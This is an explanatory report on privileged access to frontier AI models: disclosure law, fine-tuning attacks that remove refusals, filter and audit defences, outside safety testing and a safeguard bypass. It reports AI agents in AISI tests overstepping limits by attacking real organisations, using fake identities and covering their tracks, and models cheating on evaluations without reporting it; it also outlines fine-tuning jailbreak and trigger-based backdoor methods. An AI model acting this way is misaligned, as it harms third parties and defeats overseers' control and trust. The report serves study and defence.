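Developers must also report critical safety incidents to the state and disclose whether internal use of a model played a part. But the definition quoted in Goodwin's *California Moves to Regulate Frontier AI with a Focus on Catastrophic Risk* (2025) covers unauthorised access to weights, or their modification or theft, only if this results in death or bodily injury. The Grok edits would not have qualified, since they changed a prompt and injured nobody. An employee who secretly copied a model's weights might not trigger a report under this part of the definition unless someone used the copy to injure or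 kill people.

According to the Institute for Law & AI's *Whistleblower Protections in SB 53*, SB 53 explicitly protects employees responsible for managing the risk of critical safety incidents when they report catastrophic risks, and it requires large developers to offer an anonymous internal reporting channel. Other staff have less protection when they raise such concerns, even though an engineer on another team may be the one who notices misuse. Legislators also removed contractors from the protections, although developers rely on contractors to evaluate models.

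### What the companies promise

The Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that campaigns for AI safety, asked seven experts to grade company practices for its July 2026 index. Anthropic received a B- for its safety framework, OpenAI a C+ and Google DeepMind a C. These grades cover much more than insider threats. They are based on public documents and the companies' own survey answers, so they measure promises better than daily practice.

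Several of the criticisms concern company leaders. OpenAI's leadership can override the company's Safety Advisory Group, and the institute also urges OpenAI to evaluate the risks of internal use before making a model available across the company. Google DeepMind has extended its framework to internal deployment, but it is unclear which body there could halt a deployment without the executives' consent. Anthropic has committed to outside audits, which could matter more than the grades because executives are insiders too, and controls they can override do not restrain them.

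Companies can also change their voluntary promises. The institute found that all three companies had weakened or dropped pledges to pause development if their models approached danger thresholds. Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026) concluded that the voluntary system had begun to erode before governments had built a durable replacement. The companies could revise their controls on staff in the same way, though the changes to their pause pledges are not evidence that they have.

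The table shows how much an outsider can check.

| Measure | What outsiders can check | What they can't check |
|---|---|---|
| Published system prompts | The text, and whether the chatbot's answers fit it | Whether it is the complete prompt now in use |
| EU Code of Practice | Which companies have signed | Whether their insider-threat measures work |
| SB 53 safety frameworks | Whether the published version covers internal use | The redacted parts, and whether staff follow the rest |
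| SB 53 internal-use summaries | Nothing, because they are confidential | What they contain |
| Companies' own security promises | The wording, and changes between versions | Who uses helpful-only models, and how often staff get round approval rules |

An independent auditor could check much of the right-hand column without publishing secrets. With the company's permission, the auditor could ask an ordinary employee to try to change a prompt without approval, open a helpful-only model without a stated reason, and copy a harmless file stored with the weights. The auditor would then publish how many attempts succeeded and how long the company took to notice the others.

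## Fine-tuning rights

Fine-tuning means training a model further on a customer's own examples. An insurance company might upload several hundred letters it has sent to policyholders, each paired with the query it answered, so that the model learns the company's style. The developer trains the model on these pairs and gives the company access to its own version.

Fine-tuning is a form of privileged access because it lets the customer change the weights that the model's refusals depend on. A prompt steers the model without changing its weights. OpenAI also trains its cyber models to refuse less, but the company picks the training examples.

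The customer doesn't receive the weights. The fine-tuned model runs on the developer's servers, so the developer's other safeguards can still apply. *Surgery* (2026), a paper proposing one defence, argues that this arrangement makes the developer fully responsible for the model's safety.

### From upload to deployment

Fine-tuning begins when the customer uploads a file of example requests and answers. The developer knows which account sent the file, but not what the customer intends to do with the finished model.

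An automated filter then screens the examples. *Fundamental Limitations in Defending LLM Finetuning APIs* (Davies, Winsor and colleagues, 2025) reports that OpenAI's service rejected a file if too many of its examples broke the company's rules. Screening can find openly harmful text, but it can't show how the examples will change the model. It also requires the developer to inspect data that a customer may want to keep private.

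Filters differ widely in how much harmful fine-tuning data they catch. In *Fine-tuning Aligned Language Models Compromises Safety*, Qi, Zeng and colleagues (2023) ran 100 harmful examples through several filters. OpenAI's moderation tool flagged 17% of the requests and 21% of the answers, while GPT-4, used as a judge, flagged them all. But none of the filters flagged a second set of ten examples, which contained nothing openly harmful but still removed most of a model's refusals when it was fine-tuned on them.

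The developer has full control during training and can mix its own examples of refusals into the customer's data. It can measure how closely the model fits that data, but this measurement does not show what else the model has learned or forgotten.

After fine-tuning, the developer can test the model with harmful questions and withhold it if it answers too many. This catches a general loss of refusals, even an unintended one, but it can miss behaviour that appears only under conditions the tester doesn't know about. Qi and colleagues trained a version of GPT-3.5 Turbo that gave harmful answers to 4.2% of test questions, but to 63.3% when the questions included a signal that only an attacker would know.

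After deployment, classifiers can check requests and answers in real use, which no test can fully anticipate, but harmful exchanges that look ordinary are hard for them to detect.

Using all of these checks together is safer than relying on one, but not always enough. *Security in the Fine-Tuning Lifecycle of Large Language Models* (2026), a survey, describes a 2024 attack on GPT-4 by Halawi and colleagues that defeated data screening, safety examples added to the training data, a test after training, and classifiers on the model's answers.

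### How little training it took

Qi and colleagues showed in 2023 that small amounts of fine-tuning could undo a model's safety training. They tested OpenAI's GPT-3.5 Turbo and the smallest chat version of Meta's Llama 2 on 330 harmful instructions, before and after fine-tuning. GPT-4 scored the answers from 1 to 5, and the table gives the share that received the worst score.

| Training data | GPT-3.5 Turbo, before and after | Llama 2, before and after |
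|---|---|---|
| 10 openly harmful examples | 1.8% → 88.8% | 0.3% → 50.0% |
| 100 openly harmful examples | 1.8% → 91.8% | 0.3% → 80.0% |
| 10 examples with no openly harmful content | 0% → 87.3% | 0% → 68.2% |
| Alpaca, a public set of ordinary instructions | 5.5% → 31.8% | 0.3% → 16.1% |
| Dolly, a similar public set | 4.5% → 23.9% | 0.6% → 12.1% |

The starting rates differ because the researchers used different standing instructions with each dataset. Training GPT-3.5 Turbo on the ten openly harmful examples cost less than $0.20.

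The first three rows concern attackers who chose their examples to weaken the model, and the last two concern honest customers with far more data, all of it harmless. Harmless data had a smaller effect, but the effect is troubling because customers have no reason to look for it. Qi and colleagues suggest that the model may lose some of its safety training as it learns new tasks, or that training it to be more helpful may make it less likely to refuse.

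One example is a company that fine-tunes a model as a tutor for high school students and assumes that the original safety training still works. Anyone who stole that company's key would also get a model whose refusals had been weakened by the fine-tuning.

These models are now old, and Qi and colleagues told OpenAI about their results before publishing. Their test also measured the model's answers without a classifier to block harmful ones, so the figures do not show how often a present-day service would let a harmful answer through. But the problem lasted well beyond 2023. Egler, Schulman and Carlini (2025), in *Detecting Adversarial Fine-tuning with Auditing Agents*, used OpenAI's service to reproduce eight attacks on GPT models, some of them on GPT-4o and GPT-4.1, and confirmed that each produced harmful answers.

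### The limits of judging examples one by one

As a filter, GPT-4 found every openly harmful example that simpler tools had missed. But Davies and colleagues, of the UK AI Security Institute and the University of Oxford, argue that no filter that considers each example separately can solve the problem.

A filter that checks training examples one at a time has to accept any example that an honest customer might also send. If a hostile file contains only such examples, the filter will accept the whole file, whatever the examples teach the model in combination. A filter that checks the finished model's answers one at a time has the same weakness. Making either filter stricter would not help, because it would also block honest customers whose examples look the same.

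The argument depends on two assumptions. The first is that the developer allows some harmless requests that contain harmful text, such as a forum moderator asking whether a message is a threat. The second is that the model can answer the same request in several ordinary ways, so the choice between two innocent-looking answers can carry information.

The fine-tuning attacks by Davies and colleagues require a model that accepts harmful text and varies its wording, and both conditions are realistic. A developer could ban harmful text altogether, but moderators and translators would lose a legitimate service. Banning it only from the training data would not be enough, because the attacks still worked without it there. Forcing a model to answer every similar request in identical words would make it much less useful.

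Researchers tested the argument on GPT-4o through OpenAI's fine-tuning service, using multiple-choice questions about explosives and copyright violation. They also added two monitors, one for rule violations and one for suspicious exchanges. Even with both running, two versions of an attack made up of ordinary-looking exchanges went unblocked, and the model answered 82% to 100% of the questions correctly. With two older attacks, which hid harmful content in code, it answered only 16% to 34% correctly. The monitors were therefore useful against known attacks but did little against the new one.

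A correct choice among four options is much less useful to a criminal than written instructions. Davies and colleagues describe how the attack might produce free text but did not test this, and they do not consider the attack the most practical way to misuse a fine-tuning service. Their result matters more as a limit on the protection this type of filter can guarantee than as an immediate danger.

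### What changes when a defence looks across examples

The argument does not apply to a defence that examines many of a customer's examples and requests together. Such a defence could look for patterns across the examples that ordinary data would not contain, then check whether the customer's later requests fit those patterns. Developers can also use this kind of account-level analysis to monitor privileged accounts.

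Examining training examples together would make the attack harder to hide, though not impossible. Davies and colleagues also tested a more varied version of the attack, designed so that any small sample of the data would show less of a pattern. GPT-4o mini, a smaller model, still learned it with little loss of accuracy. They did not test a detector on this version, so it is unclear how much data a developer would need to examine.

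Looking for patterns across examples also takes more work than checking each one separately. Training files can be very large, and a customer may send thousands of unrelated requests between the ones that matter. Searching that much material for faint patterns will produce false alarms, which someone has to investigate.

### Auditing the finished model

Egler and colleagues tried a defence that combines several of the service's checks. They gave an AI agent the customer's dataset, the original model and the fine-tuned one, and asked it to rate the risk from 0 to 10 before deployment. The agent could read the examples, form a suspicion about what they were meant to teach, and question both models to see whether training had caused the suspected behaviour.

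An AI agent audited each of eight harmful models and five harmless ones 20 times. With all its tools, it caught 56.2% of the harmful cases at a false alarm rate of 1%, compared with 23.1% when it could only read the training data and 19.4% when it could only ask a standard set of harmful questions. The improvement supports connecting checks of the training data with tests of the model, since the agent used the data to decide which questions to ask.

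A detection rate of 56.2% still lets many attacks through. If each attempt had the same independent chance of detection, an attacker with three tries would have an 82% chance of getting at least one harmful model past the audit. The defence would be much stronger if the developer closed the account after the first detection and had identity checks that could stop the same person from opening another.

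False alarms also limit auditing. At a false alarm rate of 1%, a developer would wrongly flag about 100 of every 10,000 harmless jobs. Egler and colleagues reduced false alarms by having another agent review the results of ten separate audits. This caught 49.4% of harmful cases with no false alarms, but required more than ten times as many audits. The test included only five harmless models, so the true false alarm rate could still be above zero. Some alarms may also have been justified, since Qi and colleagues had found that harmless training can weaken refusals.

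Egler and colleagues used Claude Sonnet 4 as the auditor because the safeguards on the more capable Opus 4 made it refuse to handle some of the dangerous material. A developer that wants to use its best model as the auditor may have to give that model privileged access as well.

Davies's attack was not one of the eight attacks. The limit on filters that read one example at a time does not apply to an agent that can read the whole dataset, but nobody has shown that such an agent would find the pattern.

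### Reading the model's internal activity

Another defence monitors the model after fine-tuning, while people use it. *Towards Safeguarding LLM Fine-tuning APIs against Cipher Attacks* (Youstra et al., 2025) trains a probe, a small detector that reads a model's internal activity, to recognise harmful requests written in cipher. The idea is that a model has to decode such a request before it can answer, so its internal activity may reveal the request's hidden meaning.

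On fine-tuned versions of Llama 3.1 70B, the probe detected over 99% of harmful requests on average across seven codes, including three it had not seen in training. OpenAI's moderation tool, which reads only the text, detected almost none. A separate AI model that the researchers had told to look for codes did well on most of the seven but detected only 46% of the requests in one.

The probe needs little extra computing power, far less than repeated audits. It requires access to the model's internal activity, which a developer has but an outside customer does not. Its main weakness is its narrow scope. Youstra and colleagues did not test it against attackers who knew about the probe and tried to evade it, or against the attack by Davies and colleagues, which does not rely on coded text. So the 99% figure is no reason to expect similar protection against other attacks.

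### Making refusals harder to remove

A developer can also try to preserve refusals during training, most simply by adding examples of good refusals to the customer's data. When Qi and colleagues added 100 of them to 100 harmful examples, GPT-3.5 Turbo's rate of harmful answers fell from 91.8% to 23.0%, still far above the original 1.8%. With the harmless Alpaca data, adding 1,000 refusal examples reduced the rate only from 31.8% to 22.1%.

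*AI Security in the Foundation Model Era* (2026), another survey, divides newer defenses by when the developer applies them. Some strengthen the model before fine-tuning, others give less weight to suspicious examples during it, and others try to repair the damage afterwards. Each must also preserve the benefit customers get from fine-tuning, because they would not pay for a service that protected the model's refusals by stopping it from learning anything. *Antibody* (2026) describes balancing safety with this benefit as the developer's central challenge.

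How long a defence lasts matters as much as whether it works at first. *Safety Anchor* (2026) reports that some existing defences failed by the fifth pass through the training data, while its own method held for 50. This result is encouraging, but it comes from the method's designers. An independent test against attackers who know how the method works would be stronger evidence.

*A Few Steps Further* (2026) examines why such defences erode when training continues. It assumes an attacker who has the weights and can train for as long as they like, whereas developers of hosted models can limit the number of passes. In one of Qi's experiments, the ten examples with no openly harmful content raised GPT-3.5 Turbo's rate to 7.3% after three passes and 87.3% after ten. But Llama 2's rate had already reached 54.2% after three, so a limit that protects one model may fail on another.

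### Who can fine-tune a strong model now

OpenAI is closing the fine-tuning service that Qi, Davies and Egler used for their experiments. According to OpenAI's published timeline, on May 7, 2026, organisations that had never fine-tuned a model lost the option to do so. On July 2, the company also excluded customers who had not used a fine-tuned model in the previous 60 days. The remaining customers can create new fine-tuned versions until January 6, 2027.

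Existing fine-tuned models will keep working until OpenAI retires the models they are built on, which for GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 will be on January 14, 2027. During 2026, OpenAI's public documentation did not list the GPT-5 family as available for fine-tuning. A new customer therefore cannot use the self-serve service to fine-tune Astra or any other OpenAI model. The timeline covers only this service, so it does not rule out private arrangements with particular customers.

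OpenAI gives no reason for the closure in its timeline, so it may not have been a response to these attacks. The closure removes one way to weaken the refusals of OpenAI's models, but it also takes fine-tuning away from customers who used it for ordinary work.

Egler and colleagues also name Anthropic and Google as providers of fine-tuning, but the offers they cite date from 2024. Anthropic offered fine-tuning of Claude 3 Haiku, a small model, through Amazon Bedrock, and Google offered it for Gemini. Neither offer is evidence that customers can fine-tune those companies' strongest models today.

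Models with public weights remain open to fine-tuning without any of these checks, as Qi and colleagues' work on Llama 2 shows.

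## Outside safety testers

Some outside testers have more control over a hosted model than any paying customer, because the developer lets them run it with safeguards switched off. These testers want to find out how capable the model is without its safeguards and how much effort it takes to defeat them.

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) assessed 30 models between 2023 and 2025, according to Hurel, Glantz and Cuthbert's *Developing a Framework for Secure Third-Party Access to Frontier AI* (2026). Its American counterpart, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), tests models before release and has voluntary agreements with developers. Private testers tend to specialise. For example, Irregular measures models' cyber skills, and Apollo Research looks for models that covertly pursue their own goals.

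### What testers receive

Developers have no standard level of access for outside testers. Hurel and colleagues, writing for the Royal United Services Institute (RUSI), a British defence think tank, distinguish three levels. With black-box access, a tester can send prompts and read the answers, much like a customer. Grey-box access adds a partial view of the model's workings, such as the probabilities it assigns to possible next words, and fuller documentation of its safeguards. It may also let the tester fine-tune the model. White-box access gives the tester everything, including the weights and the training data.

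These levels describe how far a tester can see into a model. Developers decide separately which safeguards to leave on. Before GPT-6 Astra's public release, AISI tested it without cyber safeguards and could read its full chain of thought (the reasoning it writes out before acting), according to *Evaluating Whether GPT-6 Astra Performs Unsanctioned Supply-Chain Attacks* (2026).

Testers need other material to test the safeguards themselves. In September 2025, Anthropic said it had given AISI and CAISI several versions of its systems, from unprotected to fully protected. It also supplied prototypes of new safeguards, documents on their design and known weaknesses, and the scores its classifiers produced during the tests.

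### Why inside knowledge makes a test stronger

A member of the public who attacks a model sees only whether it answers. A tester who can see the classifier's score knows how close a failed attempt came and can improve on it. With a copy of the model that has no safeguards, the tester can also check whether a jailbroken answer is as good as the model's best. Knowing how the layers of safeguards fit together helps the tester work out which one failed, so the developer knows what to fix.

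This knowledge also makes a failed attack more informative. If an expert who knows the design gives up after ten hours, that is much better evidence of a strong safeguard than a stranger giving up, because the stranger may have tried the wrong things.

Such tests have led companies to fix flaws. OpenAI reported in September 2025 that CAISI had found two previously unknown vulnerabilities in ChatGPT Agent, a product that operates websites and other software for its user. Together they could have let an attacker take over a user's session, and CAISI's demonstration worked about half the time. OpenAI fixed them within one business day. AISI tested OpenAI's safeguards against biological misuse and submitted more than a dozen reports, which led to changes in monitoring, enforcement and classifier training. The institutes also found a universal jailbreak while testing Anthropic's classifiers, and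 Anthropic responded by restructuring its safeguards instead of patching that one case.

AISI also measured how long such attacks take on two models released six months apart, in its December 2025 report on trends in advanced AI. Its experts needed about ten minutes to find a universal jailbreak for biological misuse in the earlier model and more than seven hours in the later one. That is roughly 40 times as long, but still only about one working day. Most attackers lack this expertise and would probably need longer.

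The knowledge that speeds up a tester's work would also help a criminal, who could use a leaked list of known weaknesses to skip much of the search. Testers also accumulate dangerous results of their own. According to Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra*, the model found and exploited several previously unknown flaws during Irregular's tests, some of them in widely used software. Anyone who broke into the tester's files could use such flaws without access to any model. Testers' accounts are also a target. Bloomberg's source traced the April leak of Mythos Preview to a contractor that evaluated Anthropic's models.

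### AISI's runs of July 2026

On July 28, 2026, AISI discovered that agents in one of its cyber tests had been acting against real people and organisations. AISI's *Incident Report* explains that the test compared two cyber ranges, which are simulated networks where an agent has to solve a challenge such as finding protected data. AISI switched off the developers' cyber classifiers to measure the models' full capability, and gave the agents internet access so that they could download tools. It tested seven models, with 122 runs in total.

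| Model | Runs | Unsanctioned actions |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos 5 | 43 | 17, in nine runs |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 35 | 2, in one run |
| Five other models | 44 | None |

Mythos 5 went out of bounds in 21% of its runs, but this is not a reliable estimate of how often it would do so elsewhere. Most of the out-of-bounds actions came from one agent's sustained effort, and the runs were not independent because later agents found and reused accounts and other material that an earlier one had left online.

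The most serious case was an attempted supply-chain attack, in which an attacker slips malicious code into software that other people install. A Mythos 5 agent proposed such code to a real open-source project and used fake identities to pressure the project's maintainer to accept it. When someone publicly challenged the proposal, the agent edited its earlier activity to make it look harmless. The maintainer refused the code. AISI found no resulting real-world harm, but it concedes that several cases came close and that avoiding harm depended on human vigilance.

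The activity began on July 25. AISI noticed it three days later, when its general security monitoring flagged data leaving through Tor, a network that hides where traffic comes from. Staff stopped every run within an hour. AISI had not been monitoring the agents for this kind of behaviour while they worked.

AISI says the agents broke the rules partly because the task was very hard and because errors in some prompts led them to believe that they could not succeed within the rules. But agents also broke the rules in some runs where they had the instructions they needed. OpenAI adds that the prompt listed the networks the agents could attack and several systems they could not, but did not explain how they could use the internet. AISI also admits that it was too slow to reconsider internet access as models became more capable.

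The developers had allowed AISI to disable the classifiers, and AISI used that access for its intended purpose. Stricter vetting would not have helped, because the tester was honest. The danger came from the model's choices and from a set-up that let the model act on them.

Testers also cannot rely on a model to admit what it has done. In separate work on cheating in cyber evaluations, AISI found that every model it tested tried to cheat, by going outside the task's scope or breaking its rules. The models did not reliably report the cheating when asked, and often did not mention it in their chain of thought.

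### Tests that reached real organisations

AISI had deliberately left internet access on. At Anthropic, a misconfiguration left a third party's testing environment connected to the open internet, and Claude models gained unauthorised access to the systems of three organisations, according to Help Net Security's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra ran supply chain attacks despite being told not to* (2026). Anadolu Agency's *Anthropic says Claude models breached 3 organizations during cybersecurity tests* (2026) identifies the models as Opus 4.7, Mythos 5 and an internal model. The evaluations dated back to April, and Anthropic disclosed the breaches on July 30. A malicious software package from Mythos 5 ran on 15 systems.

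AISI's *GPT-6 Astra performs unsanctioned supply-chain attacks in simulations* (2026) lists among recent incidents a Reuters report that a Meta model also hacked another company during testing. Axios' *Safety testers find more examples of OpenAI, Anthropic models hacking during testing* (2026) reports that AISI and a second independent tester both disclosed cases on August 4, and that models had sometimes compromised outside systems. The Hugging Face break-in began in one of OpenAI's own tests, so outside testers were not unusually careless.

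Accidental connections are the easier problem. A tester can block all outside traffic by default and confirm before each run that a harmless request to the internet fails. If the test needs the internet, the tester has to restrict what the agent can do there, which requires guessing what a capable agent might try.

### Astra in a simulated internet

AISI then tested whether Astra would behave similarly, this time without access to the real internet. It used Petri, a tool in which AI models simulate the test environment, including the outside projects and people that the agent might contact. AISI ran each scenario five times, for up to 200 turns. Some scenarios began with a summary of work already done, like those agents use when a task involves more text than they can handle at once. Such summaries had played a part in the July incident.

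UK AISI asked the models only to complete a cybersecurity evaluation, but GPT-6 Astra completed a supply-chain attack on out-of-scope software in 29.2% of runs, according to Constantin's *GPT-6 Astra ran supply-chain attacks in 29.2% of UK AISI simulations* (2026). GPT-5.6 Sol did so in 6.3% of runs. GPT-5.5 never did, though AISI gave it fewer scenarios.

Astra often asked for permission before attacking, which neither of the older models did. It always received an automated reply telling it to use its best judgement. Astra sometimes took this as approval, even after noting that no human had written the reply. A request for permission is therefore a weak safeguard unless a person answers it or the system blocks the action until someone does.

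Clearer instructions greatly reduced attacks but didn't eliminate them. AISI took the ten scenarios most likely to trigger an attack and told Astra more plainly that anything not on the list was out of scope. Full attacks fell from 26 of 50 runs to 4 of 49. Because AISI had picked these scenarios for their high attack rates, rerunning them unchanged might also have produced somewhat fewer attacks, but chance is unlikely to explain such a large fall.

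These results conflict with OpenAI's own. In the company's simulation of the Hugging Face test, Astra avoided forbidden targets, while Sol often did not. In AISI's scenarios, which were modelled on other incidents, Astra looked like the worse-behaved model. Both results may be right, because a model can learn to avoid one kind of misconduct without learning to respect the limits of a task in general. AISI warns that its method draws on past incidents and that testers also need ways to find failures that no earlier model has shown.

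The figures do not predict how often Astra would attack real projects. AISI considers simulation awareness the main limitation, since the model may have behaved differently after noticing signs that its environment was artificial. AISI also tested Astra without OpenAI's cyber safeguards, which would probably have blocked much of the behaviour. Those safeguards offer less reassurance about people with privileged access than about ordinary users, because people with privileged access may run the model with them loosened.

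### RUSI's framework for tester access

Hurel and colleagues published their framework in May 2026, two months before AISI's incident. They drew on three workshops and individual consultations, with 39 experts in all. Google, which supported the project, has an interest as a developer in how much access outsiders get, but the paper does not necessarily represent Google's views.

The framework covers evaluation companies and independent researchers who test closed models, but not regulators or law enforcement. Its threat model has seven categories: theft of the model, reconstruction of it from knowledge of how the developer built it, tampering, jailbreaks, accidental exposure, stolen credentials, and access that continues after a test should have ended. Hurel and colleagues rate how much each type of access adds to each risk. The table shows some of these ratings.

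| What the tester can do | Model theft | Jailbreak | Accidental exposure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Send prompts and read answers | Medium | High | Low |
| Read the model's internals | High | Medium | High |
| Change the model's internals | Medium | High | Medium |
| See evaluation data and results | Not applicable | Medium | High |

A high rating means an attack would be much harder without that access. The ratings are expert judgements, which the authors call indicative. They are still a useful warning about test results, which can reveal known vulnerabilities and defences but which a company might handle less carefully than model weights.

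Hurel and colleagues recommend technical measures, procedures and contract terms for each risk. To guard against stolen credentials, they suggest using hardware security keys, giving each tester only the access the job requires, making credentials expire automatically, monitoring for unusual activity, and assessing the tester's security before access begins. To prevent theft of the model, the developer could have testers work in an environment that does not let them export it, and log and review their sessions.

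Developers alone would be responsible for the technical measures and would share nearly all the other duties with testers. The framework names no outside body to enforce these duties. It assumes that developers and testers have a contract or memorandum of understanding, so in practice a developer could enforce the rules by ending a tester's access. The tester has no equally simple remedy if the developer neglects its duties.

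The framework would have done little to prevent the July incident. Hurel and colleagues recognise misbehaviour by the model as a source of risk, but they concentrate on people's malice and mistakes. Their ratings for a model's tools and network connections cover ways for an attacker to get in, but not what the model might do to others through the same connections. They have no separate rating for a model with its classifiers off.

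AISI's planned changes address part of this gap. Its staff will have to justify internet access for each evaluation, and its cyber ranges will get finer controls on network traffic. AISI is also introducing monitoring that can flag or block out-of-scope actions as they happen, and extra checks that a task can be solved by the intended route. These rules do not bind private testers or the developers' own teams.

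### The cost to independent scrutiny

Tighter rules could make it harder for outsiders to test models. Hurel and colleagues acknowledge that restricted access can prevent evaluators from identifying risks, and cite research showing that some developers gave outsiders almost no access to unreleased models. Staff screening and security assessments also take time and money, which a university group or a small firm may not have. A developer could also use security as a pretext for excluding a tester who had embarrassed it.

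Without AISI's access to Astra, the public would have had only the more flattering results of OpenAI's own simulation. Socket's *GPT-6 Astra Attempts Supply Chain Attacks Against Open Source Maintainers in Testing* points out that OpenAI's launch announcement left out the independent findings, although the system card, the longer technical document published with the model, described them. AISI also published its own 32-page report, so readers did not have to rely on OpenAI's summary.

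Still, many security rules do not limit what a tester can learn. Hardware keys and expiring credentials protect a tester's account without hiding anything from the tester. A test can also be useful without internet access. In December 2026, AISI published results from Zero Energy, a simulated company network with no deliberately planted way in. AISI's *Cyber Testing of GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6 Astra* (2026) confirms that the models ran without cyber safeguards, and Mathur's *OpenAI GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve hardest cybersecurity simulation* reports that the internet was off. GPT-6.2 Astra completed all 12 of its runs and GPT-6 Astra all 11 that ran to the end, while GPT-5.6 Sol completed none. AISI had again made a configuration error that gave the models more access to the simulated network than it intended. The error made the task easier, but because the internet was off, it did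 not give the models a route to anyone outside.

Isolation has drawbacks, because a model may detect that its environment is artificial and some tests need live services to be realistic. For those tests, a tester could allow connections to a short list of approved sites and have a person approve any other connection.

The objection is much stronger when rules restrict what testers may examine or publish. Hurel and colleagues propose that testers report dangerous dual-use capabilities to the developer within a fixed number of hours, and that good-faith research receive legal protection. Prompt reporting gives the developer time to respond before others learn of the problem. But a contract should also specify when the tester may publish, or the developer could keep an unwelcome finding secret indefinitely.

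## Amazon's bypass of Claude Fable 5

In June 2026, Amazon researchers found a way past Fable 5's safeguards. No published account mentions a testing contract for these researchers. Anthropic had released the model on June 9. Two days later, Amazon's chief executive was discussing the bypass with the US Treasury Secretary, and by the night of June 12 no customer could use the model.

The dates of the release, the government's order and the model's return are well established because Anthropic published them. Most of what is known about the conversations between those events comes from people who spoke to reporters anonymously, and their accounts often conflict.

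### From release to shutdown

Anthropic released Fable 5 to the public on a Tuesday, along with Mythos 5, the less restricted version for Glasswing partners. Axios' *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable* (2026) cites a source close to the company who said that Anthropic had told the government about the release several times and that the government had not objected.

*The week that changed AI* (Herrera and Nolan, 2026) gives the fullest account of what followed. Amazon's researchers discovered the bypass while testing the new model, and Amazon promptly told Anthropic. On Thursday, June 11, Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, mentioned the finding to White House officials during a call about an unrelated matter. They encouraged him to tell Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent, and he did so the same day. Jassy also told Bessent that he was worried about the cyber capabilities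 of all the most advanced models, including those of other developers. This account comes from two unnamed people familiar with Amazon.

If they are right, the finding reached the government almost by accident. Financial Express' *How an Amazon warning likely triggered US crackdown on Anthropic’s AI model* relays a different version from Politico, whose unnamed source said that the government had asked Amazon for feedback on the model. Amazon has confirmed neither version. Its spokesperson said only that governments often seek the company's advice on security risks and that it does not share the details. According to Axios' sources, at least five other companies also contacted senior officials on Thursday evening and Friday morning, but the article does not name them.

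Accounts of Friday, June 12, differ over how much warning Anthropic had. An official told Axios that the administration had spent hours that morning trying to persuade the company to withdraw the model. A source at Anthropic said the government called at 1 p.m. and gave the company 90 minutes to take both models down, citing a "national security threat" but giving no further details. Anthropic said the formal order arrived at 5:21 p.m., and both models were offline by about 10 p.m.

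### What the order required

The order, a letter from Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick, required Anthropic to get government approval before making Fable 5 or Mythos 5 available to anyone abroad or to any foreign national in the United States. It threatened criminal and civil penalties. US export rules treat giving controlled technology to a foreign national inside the country as an export, so the order applied to a Canadian engineer working for Anthropic in California as well as to a customer in Canada.

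Anthropic had no reliable way to check its users' nationality in real time, so it shut off both models for everyone, including the Americans whom the order did not cover. Its other models stayed available.

Dawn's *US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence* (2026), a Reuters report, says Lutnick's letter cited the risk that military intelligence users in China, Russia or other countries of concern could deploy the models. Anthropic complained that the letter gave no specific details about the concern. Both may be accurate, since a letter can name a general danger without explaining what made it urgent.

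An export control is a poor tool against a jailbreak because it restricts who may use a model and leaves the model's behavior unchanged. If Anthropic had been able to apply the order as written, an American criminal could have kept using the bypass while a British hospital's security team lost access to the model. Jimmy Goodrich, a senior fellow at a University of California institute, said the order "was not well thought-out", according to The Straits Times' *Amazon voiced concerns about Anthropic AI models before US government’s crackdown*. Charlie Bullock, a researcher at the Institute for Law & AI, told Herrera and Nolan that the order stood on "very shaky legal ground". He argued that the powers behind it were never designed for publicly accessible AI systems, especially where users only send requests to the model. The government lifted the order, apparently before any court had ruled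 on it.

### How the models came back

Senior Anthropic staff were in Washington by Sunday, June 14, but two days later the talks had reached an impasse, according to Herrera and Nolan. The first concession came on June 26. A second letter from Lutnick, quoted in Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026), exempted Anthropic's foreign staff, as well as a list of approved organisations and their foreign employees, from the licence requirement for Mythos 5. The letter did not address the restrictions on Fable 5, as the law firm Mayer Brown (2026) points out.

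| Period | Fable 5 | Mythos 5 |
|---|---|---|
| June 9 to 12 | General release | Glasswing partners |
| June 12 to 26 | No customers | No customers |
| June 26 to 30 | No customers | More than 100 approved US institutions |
| From July 1 | General release | Access restored after the controls ended |

The figure of more than 100 institutions comes from the Washington Examiner's *US releases Anthropic’s Mythos model to companies and agencies after block*. The version with fewer safeguards returned first because the government could review a list of institutions, while it had no comparable way to review Fable's public users. Only the safeguards kept those users from using the model's hacking skills, which is probably why Fable could not return until it had a new classifier.

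The Commerce Department lifted the controls on both models on June 30. According to DW, a letter seen by Reuters said that Anthropic had agreed, among other things, to detect and address security risks proactively. Fable 5 returned the next day, after being unavailable for more than 18 days.

The order also affected Anthropic's competitors. Semafor's *US releases powerful Anthropic model Mythos to some US companies* reports that OpenAI released GPT-5.6 on June 26 to a short list of government-approved partners. Two weeks earlier, an unnamed person described the order to Axios as a "de-facto licensing regime", and an official said that any model at or above Mythos's level would have to go through the administration.

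### What the bypass produced

According to Anthropic, the researchers got Fable 5 to identify a number of software vulnerabilities and, in one case, to write code that showed how to exploit the vulnerability.

Katie Moussouris, founder of the security company Luta Security, read Amazon's report at Anthropic's request. In her company's *The Fable 5 Export Controls Harm US Cyber Defense*, she explains that the researchers used open-source code with publicly known flaws and new code in which they had planted flaws. By this account, the test could show whether Fable would do work that its safeguards were supposed to block, but it did not give anyone a new way into real software.

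Anthropic tested other models on the same flaws. Many models less capable than Fable 5 also found them, including Anthropic's own Opus 4.8, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and the Chinese model Kimi K2.7. Every model Anthropic tested could reproduce the exploit demonstration, even Haiku 4.5, one of its small models. Anyone who wanted this particular output could have got it from another model without bypassing any safeguards.

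This is good evidence that the output was harmless, but finding flaws that every model can find does not show how much of Fable's greater skill the technique released. A better test would use the technique on flaws that only Mythos can find. Anthropic says the technique exposed no capabilities unique to Mythos, but it has not published detailed results that outsiders could check. According to Moussouris, the Amazon researchers also ran their tests on Mythos and Opus, though easy flaws would limit that comparison too.

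Anthropic says the bypass reached only into Fable's safety margin, meaning that the technique got Fable to do routine defensive work but nothing the safeguards mainly exist to prevent.

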